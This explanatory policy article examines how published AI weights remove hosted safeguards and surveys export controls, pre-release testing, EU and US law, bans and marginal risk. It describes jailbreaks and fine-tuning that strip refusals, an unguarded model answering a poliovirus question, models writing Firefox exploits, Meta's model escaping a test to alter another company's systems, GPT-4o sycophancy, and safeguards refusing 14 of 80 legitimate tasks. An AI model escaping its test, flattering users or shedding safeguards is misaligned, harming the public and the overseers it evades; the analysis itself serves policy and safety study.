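# Open-weight AI models, compute monitoring and the role of cloud providers in preventing misuse

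## What changes when a model's weights are published

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download them. A closed model runs only on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls, and people use it by sending requests over the internet. Criminals can try to misuse either kind, for example for cyberattacks or fraud, but who can stop them depends on which kind they use. Two events in the summer of 2026 show how large this difference is.

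On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

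The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for some export. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips bound for China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call this order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train one. The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a hosted model sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic "released" any technology to that person. The order still worked at once, because one company could cut off access to the model.

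On 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, eleven days after announcing the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on the distribution site Hugging Face, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the technical word for weights. The files total 1.56 terabytes and would fit on one external hard drive. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the same day that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already offered the model from seven providers. Nobody can do to Kimi K3 what Anthropic did to Fable 5, because even if Moonshot closed its own service and Hugging Face deleted the page, other people would still have their copies.

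The published model, Kimi K3, is competitive with the withdrawn one, Fable 5. In Moonshot's own comparison, Fable 5 scored higher on six of nine coding tests and Kimi K3 on three. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Hedlin (2026) cites this estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* and adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

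### What is in the file

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the model's weights by multiplying and adding, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one piece, appends it to the text and starts again. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and calculates probabilities for about 160,000 possible pieces of text at each step.

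Training sets the weights, which start as more or less random numbers. The developer's software has the model predict the next piece of a text whose continuation is already known, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of pieces of text, the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. No single weight has a meaning a person could read, so nobody can open the file and delete the dangerous parts as they could delete a chapter from a book.

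Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. It takes little computing power because the weights need only small changes. A hospital might fine-tune a model to match its own style of notes. The same method can train a model to stop refusing requests.

Training, fine-tuning and inference all need compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while others, such as Kimi K3, need specialised hardware. Kimi K3's design reduces the compute needed by using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each piece of text. Moonshot also stores most of the weights in a four-bit format, at about half a byte each, which lets the model fit into 1.56 terabytes.

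A user needs an inference program to run the weights file, and good ones are free. Moonshot AI lists several on the model's page, with the one-line command that starts each. Together, the weights, the architecture (the plan of the calculation) and the program make a complete working model that can run without contacting the developer.

### What a host controls, and what happens to it on download

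A company that hosts its own model handles every request and answer, and can act at either point. It can also give different customers different levels of access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks), and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange as it happens, block apparent attacks and pass the request to a weaker model. Staff later search the records for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days for that purpose.

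The June order followed a failure of these safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic played down the finding because every other model it tested, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. But within about two weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic concedes that probably no provider can make a model immune to every jailbreak, or method of bypassing its safeguards. Safeguards on a hosted model can therefore fail, but the host can find the flaw and fix it for all users at once. They also interfere with legitimate work. When Moonshot ran Fable 5 through its in-house coding benchmark, which includes some security tasks, the safeguards diverted or refused 14 of 80 tasks.

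*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods give no reliable assurance once the weights are public. The table lists the main controls.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once someone has copied the file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The host decides who gets an account and what proof to ask for | The user needs no account |
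| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | Refusals come with the file, but the user can fine-tune them away |
| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The user can simply not run them |
| Logs | The host keeps requests and can search them | Any record sits on the user's own machine |
| Bans | The host closes the account | There is no account to close |
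| Patches | One update changes the model for everybody | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The host turns the model off | The developer can only stop offering new downloads |

Refusals and filters fail for different reasons. A filter is a separate program. The developer may publish it with the weights, but whoever runs the model chooses whether to run the filter too. A refusal is part of the weights, so it is copied with them, and removing it takes deliberate work. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

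The last two rows of the table matter most when a developer discovers a fault after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. When they wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch.

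The developer also stops learning what people do with the model. Users modify it, merge it with other models and pass it on, often across borders, and researchers find it hard to establish how far a model has spread or who introduced a harmful change. This makes it harder to judge how much damage open weights cause.

Some of these controls remain after the weights are published, but they pass from the developer to whoever operates the computer running the model. Each provider that sells access to Kimi K3 through its own machines can check its customers, filter their requests, keep logs and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. Control disappears only where the operator is the person seeking to misuse the model, or where the operator rents out a machine without looking at what runs on it.

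Many users want the control that published weights give them. A developer that keeps the power to cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital or a ministry. Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a downloaded weight file "can be copied, run on your own machines, and kept forever", and that this attracts governments wary of depending on a foreign supplier. The June shutdown strengthened their case. One day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as something any business could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. Safety researchers also benefit, because they can examine and alter a model's internals without asking permission. For example, the publication of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its day.

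### Why licences and download forms do not fill the gap

Almost every open-weight model comes with a licence, and some require users to fill in a form with their name and purpose before downloading. Kimi K3's licence is permissive. Moonshot grants "any person" the right to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model free of charge. Companies that sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months need a separate agreement before they use Kimi K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The only other conditions are that users keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

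These terms constrain people who can be found and have something to lose. A large hosting company will sign the agreement, because Moonshot would notice if it did not and could sue. Someone planning extortion has already decided to break a more serious law, so the duty to comply with "applicable laws and regulations" does little more to deter them. A stricter licence that listed forbidden uses would have the same problem, because Moonshot would still have to learn of the use and identify the user.

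A download form leaves a record that may help an investigator later, but the applicant can give a false name, and the record covers only the first recipient. Under a licence like Kimi K3's, that recipient may lawfully pass the file to anyone else without requiring a form. Forms can record a download and licences can forbid a use, but neither fully controls access, which would require the ability to decide who may use a model and for what, and to end that use.

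### Where someone can still step in

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but governments can still act at the right chokepoints. There are four places to look for these chokepoints.

The earliest chance to prevent misuse is before release, when a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model can do after someone has stripped its safeguards, give access in stages, or decide not to publish. This is the only time a single decision covers every future copy, and the developer has to base it on a forecast of what people will do with the model.

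After a model's weights are published, the sites that distribute them, chiefly Hugging Face, can take the model down or require users to fill in a form before downloading it. Removal makes a model harder to get but doesn't affect existing copies, and Casper and colleagues report that these platforms struggle to identify and remove even the models that break their own rules. The US administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The proposal is part of a wider dispute over restricting open weights.

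Open weights let people do as they like with a model, but only if they have "access to the needed computing power" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Many people who lack the chips rent them over the internet from a cloud provider. What the provider can see depends on what it sells. In a managed model service, the provider runs the model and the customer only sends requests, so the provider can filter and log them. In raw compute rental, the customer rents a machine and runs any software on it, and the provider may know little more than who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used. Compute monitoring means recording or inspecting who uses compute, how much and for what. Verifying a customer's identity is called know-your-customer (KYC), a term taken from banking.

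The last place to stop misuse is at the harmful act itself, such as a break-in, a fraudulent transfer or the purchase of a dangerous material. Police, banks, network defenders and suppliers already try to stop these acts and don't need to know which model, if any, the offender used, but they may act too late to prevent the harm.

### Four views and four disputed questions

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how to prevent misuse. Some want developers to test a model and reduce its risks before publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes a similar position and rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Others would let developers publish, and would use the law and better defences against those who do harm. A third group wants cloud providers to identify the customers who rent their computers and check for signs of misuse.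 Opponents of this approach say cloud providers should not monitor their customers at all, because doing so would harm privacy and lawful work.

Much of the debate depends on four questions of fact and law. Can any safeguard survive in a model that users can retrain? How much compute does serious misuse require, and can a malicious user get it without renting it? What can a cloud provider detect about the work on its machines without reading its customers' data? And what must or may the provider tell the police if it finds signs of misuse?

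## The case for testing models before their weights are published

Supporters of testing want models tested before publication because a developer cannot repair or withdraw a model once its weights are public. They also argue that tests must show what a model can do without its safeguards, since users can strip these out of a published model. In their view, a company that would not host a model for the public with its safeguards switched off should not publish the weights either.

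If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, for example, everyone would have something close to Mythos 5, the less restricted version that the company reserves for trusted partners.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for mandatory testing in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks a ban on business use would do little to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

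Amodei would require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it has alignment problems, such as acting against its developer's intentions. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to establish whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than assuming that open-weight models would fail.

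Amodei worries mainly about biology. A July 2026 open letter defended open weights partly on the ground that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more. In his view, a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to deliver even when everything goes well. He offers this as a possibility to test, and his post contains no evidence that any current open-weight model could give such help. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells closed models that compete with free ones, though its own models would have to pass the same tests.

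A common objection is that testing a model with its safeguards is pointless if users can remove them afterwards. MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). The comparison is weak because customers usually fine-tune a closed model through the host's service, where the host can inspect the training examples and refuse the job. Distillation also takes many requests, which a host may notice.

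Testers can remove a model's safeguards themselves before its weights are published, then assess what it can do without them. MacCarthy describes an informal test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused such requests. A full test would also need experts to check whether the answer was correct and whether it gave an attacker anything they couldn't find in a library or through a search engine.

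### Turning test results into a decision

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of release that depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Developers would still publish most models openly. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank vets researchers before sharing health data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

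Some proponents of pre-release testing want public AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods. One method they recommend is the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. Without a common standard, each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so they can't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but no shared rule required DeepSeek to test for that danger. OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model that summer, citing safety concerns, but it did so voluntarily, under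 its own testing framework and without outside oversight.

Opponents of this approach mostly disagree with its supporters about who should bear the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would allow publication only on credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks. The essay *Responsibility follows control* concedes that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting a release. But it would block one only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When testers are unsure, as they often will be about rare catastrophes, the developer could publish the model under the second rule but not under the first.

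Another objection is that testing would delay releases. The investor David Sacks calls a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. But American developers of closed models already wait. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. Sacks's point about China is harder to answer, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

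### What American law covers

American export controls do not apply to "published" technology, meaning technology made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Open weights fit that definition. Oddly, a developer might therefore need a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to release the same weights to the whole world.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced a control on weights with this gap. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the category ECCN 4E091 and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. *The Open Weight Paradox* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ calculations in training and quotes the rule's exemption for published models.

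The Bureau's reasons for controlling closed weights also apply to open ones. It warned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It also wanted new models to spread in stages, so that people could understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the weights spread globally. This second reason is close to the argument for testing models before publication. The Bureau still exempted open weights, in keeping with its general practice, and said it wanted to address only the starkest risks.

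The control hardly took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule that mainly concerns chips and remote access to them.

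Congress or the Bureau could extend export controls to open weights, but an article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to verify the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The Constitution may also limit what the government can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

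After an executive order of 2 June 2026, White House officials drew up a voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that this framework, too, would exempt open-weight models in general, whether American or Chinese. The article relies on three unnamed people familiar with the policy, whose text the White House had not yet released. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were trying to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

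MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt open models from safety checks. His best example is Meta. An outside testing firm's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, the government would not vet the newer model because its weights would be public, even though Meta would be less able to correct a fault in it.

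Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on 9 July and disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks later. A model with published weights can spread widely in that time, so a testing rule for open models would have to make developers wait for the results and disclose them before publishing the weights.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what MacCarthy wants. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Only the last two duties apply to developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence.

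The Act withdraws this relief when a model poses "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to developers of both open and closed models, including foreign developers that put a model on the European market.

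The European threshold is ten times lower than the one in ECCN 4E091, and the difference matters for current models. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per active weight for each piece of text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so a model of its design would cross the European threshold after about 16 trillion pieces of text and the American one after about 160 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. A developer who trained a model like Kimi K3 on that much text would face the full European duties, but the American control would not apply, even without its exemption for published models.

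European law still does not require a regulator to approve each model before publication. Developers evaluate their own models, and the EU's AI Office can investigate and fine them. Özcan and colleagues worry that in practice closed models could face strict scrutiny while equally capable open ones are released with little oversight. They want the AI Office's network of evaluators to develop methods specifically for open-weight models.

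### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals by members of Congress for overseeing the most advanced models. None has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
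| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how the bills would treat open weights. That will depend largely on how each bill defines release, deployment and the developers it covers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which suits open weights well if publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before the company used it, even internally, so testing would also come before the weights were published.

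Emergency powers are poorly suited to open-weight models. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. A developer could comply by shutting down its own service and removing its download page, but it could not recall other people's copies. The SAFE AI Act has a related problem. Its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but according to Hashim and colleagues, most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model from being published only if it learned of the danger in time.

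The July version of the FRONTIER Act also set thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending to decide which developers it covered, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A revenue threshold could leave out a company that gives a powerful model away and earns little from it.

The effect of two other bills on open-weight models depends on their wording. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers cannot keep that ability over copies on other people's machines, so if the duty covered those copies, it would amount to a ban on publishing the most powerful models. It would change little if it covered only the developer's own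 service. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026) exempts any "fully open-source model" from its transparency rules, but many open-weight developers do not release their training data and code, so their models might not qualify.

### Whether a ban could be enforced

Mandatory tests need some consequence for failure. MacCarthy accepts that this means banning dangerous models that fail, including open-weight ones. He quotes an objection from the reporter Tony Peng, who says people share published weights around the world "in minutes". Peng argues that a US ban would therefore stop law-abiding companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway.

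MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. People also need somewhere to get the weights, such as Hugging Face, and somewhere to run them, such as the large cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The US can regulate all four companies. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it.

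Past leaks and withdrawals support Peng's view that copies survive. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People shared the files over BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between users' computers, so no central site held the only copy. Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice for a program that fetched the files, but by then hobbyists were already running the smaller versions on laptops.

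The LLaMA leak also exposes a weakness in the middle tier that Özcan and colleagues propose. Meta used much the same arrangement, letting approved researchers download the weights, and one leak defeated it. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave the host.

In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights and soon put them back online. When the company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face that August, users uploaded another copy there.

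These cases only partly test MacCarthy's proposal, because Microsoft and Runway withdrew their models voluntarily and the licences let other people redistribute them. Under a legal ban, Hugging Face would have to remove re-uploaded copies too. It could find exact copies by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so it would need a more elaborate check to find fine-tuned or compressed versions. Cloud providers would face a similar difficulty when they rent out machines without seeing which model a customer runs.

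A model's size also affects how well a ban could work. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download, and running the model requires specialised hardware. Losing access to the large clouds would be an obstacle for many would-be users of Kimi K3, but would hardly affect someone with a model that runs on a laptop. Even so, people could download Kimi K3 much faster than any government is likely to test it, ban it and have the copies removed.

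Banning a dangerous model after its weights are published could keep it out of ordinary businesses and make it less convenient for casual offenders. That might reduce common crimes such as fraud, where the harm grows with the number of people involved. It would do much less to prevent a biological attack, because one determined group with one surviving copy could be enough to carry it out. Testing before publication therefore matters more when a single misuse could do more harm.

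### Restricting Chinese models

A testing rule that bound only American developers would leave out most of the leading open-weight models. In July 2026 both the American and the Chinese governments seemed ready to restrict Chinese models, though for different reasons. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. The Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. Adding Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi K3. Kratsios's complaint was also about copying American technology, and a model built without distillation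 could be just as dangerous.

The American plans then appeared to lose momentum. In August the White House was reportedly exempting open models from its testing framework. The November export rule removed the control on weights, and none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists would restrict downloading or using a Chinese model. That month Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

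Uren cites reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. He expects the Chinese government to grow uncomfortable with companies publishing ever more powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. But in a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster cautions that this line should be read together with Xi's next point, the need to "ensure security and controllability". China's rules on generative AI also give equal weight to development and security. In mid-August, Webster judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

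Amodei and MacCarthy conclude that testing needs China's cooperation. Amodei thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from an attack. MacCarthy points out that the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, and he argues that the administration has given up that leverage by exempting open models.

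Without such an agreement, American tests could still give some warning. The UK AI Security Institute compared Chinese models released in mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, and estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. If the gap stays about that size, a dangerous hacking ability that testers find in a new closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one within months, and network defenders would have that long to prepare. The gap may already be smaller, since Uren considers Kimi K3 a significant advance on the models the institute examined.

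## The case for publishing weights and acting against harmful use

People who oppose restrictions on open weights accept that nobody can recall a published model, but they argue that restrictions would do more harm than good because open weights increase competition and outside scrutiny and make defensive tools more widely available. In their view, the law should punish the person who commits a break-in or a fraud, hold each company responsible for the decisions it controls, and rarely stop a developer from publishing.

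### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this position is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* counts 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google signed within about a day, and Amazon joined later. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

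The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying a leading developer for every task. They say that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also say that outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Finally, they want defenders to have models as capable as the ones attackers use.

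They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but want protections based on demonstrated harms rather than on the assumption that closed models are safer. They ask the government to widen access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They do not propose how to deal with a model that turns out to be dangerous after publication.

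Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that open models create customers for Nvidia's chips while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on Nvidia less. Replit, which sells software tools built on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones. OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller cloud providers CoreWeave and Lambda also signed. They can earn money by renting chips to customers who run open models, whoever developed them. These commercial interests don't make the signatories wrong, and Anthropic had a commercial reason not to sign.

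### Responsibility for harm

The signatories say little about who should answer for harm. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to publish. A company that builds a product on the model decides which data and tools the model can access and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

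Buytaert gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run software. The model may generate a command that deletes a database, but the command works only if someone has given the agent permission to run it. He compares this layered approach to road safety, where manufacturers certify that cars meet government standards, drivers need a licence, and a bar that serves a drunk customer may be liable for a later crash.

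The principle works well for careless products, where a company can add an approval step or restrict a permission. It offers less protection against a criminal who runs a model on their own computer, because that person both builds the product and uses it, and will not restrict themselves. The law can still punish them afterwards.

American policy already relies partly on prosecution. The executive order of 2 June 2026 tells the attorney general to give priority to AI-enabled computer crime under existing laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to ComplexDiscovery, the order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

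Laws on sexual abuse imagery can target both the act and the tools made for it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law in England and Wales with US law. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of adults without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but not to create them. England and Wales criminalise creation too. In 2026 they also made it an offence to create, possess or distribute an image generator produced with the intention of making child sexual abuse material.

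This offence depends on intent, so a developer can still publish a general-purpose image model that someone else might misuse. But prosecutors need evidence of what a modified model was made for, and Mai and colleagues say researchers do not yet have a settled way to tell whether a model is specialised for abuse.

### How to measure the added risk

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly widespread harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger, not just move access to another country or website. In July 2026, he wrote that he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

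The first condition is a test of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. Rishi Bommasani and co-authors made this idea central to a Stanford policy brief in December 2023 and a later article in *Science*. They found that the evidence of added danger was limited compared with the alarm in the policy debate. They advised against blanket restrictions and preferred capability thresholds and post-release controls. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the evidence and not restrict open weights immediately.

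Models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison needs new evidence. It also has to be made for a specific misuse, because the same model may add a lot of risk in one field and almost none in another. One such misuse is exploiting software flaws. Developers of the Firefox browser sometimes publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to use against people who still have the old version.

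To find the marginal risk, an assessor would first ask how hard this work is without AI. Anthropic says a shortage of people skilled in reverse engineering (working out how software behaves by taking it apart) has historically limited it.

The assessor would then ask what closed models add. Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Anthropic's public models, built eight working exploits without human help when Anthropic gave it 18 recent Firefox fixes. The public models could also build some exploits, but fewer, when Anthropic turned their safeguards off. An outsider using those models would have to get past the safeguards and keep their account from being closed.

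An open-weight model removes both obstacles. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which this research group used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into exploits. The exploits worked on six releases of the browser, needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

The marginal risk is how much more an attacker can do with GLM-5.3 than with their own skills, other tools and the closed models available to them. A government hacking team with its own experts may gain little, while a criminal who lacks that expertise and cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may gain a great deal. The two experiments do not measure this difference exactly, because neither compared the models' success on the same fixes with the closed model's safeguards switched on.

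An assessor should also subtract what defenders gain from the release, but only the help they could not have got from a closed model. For example, Anthropic worked with Mozilla and used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so this benefit did not depend on open weights.

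### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk depends heavily on how capable open models are compared with closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind this estimate. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

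GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Other measurements give different answers depending on the model and the test:

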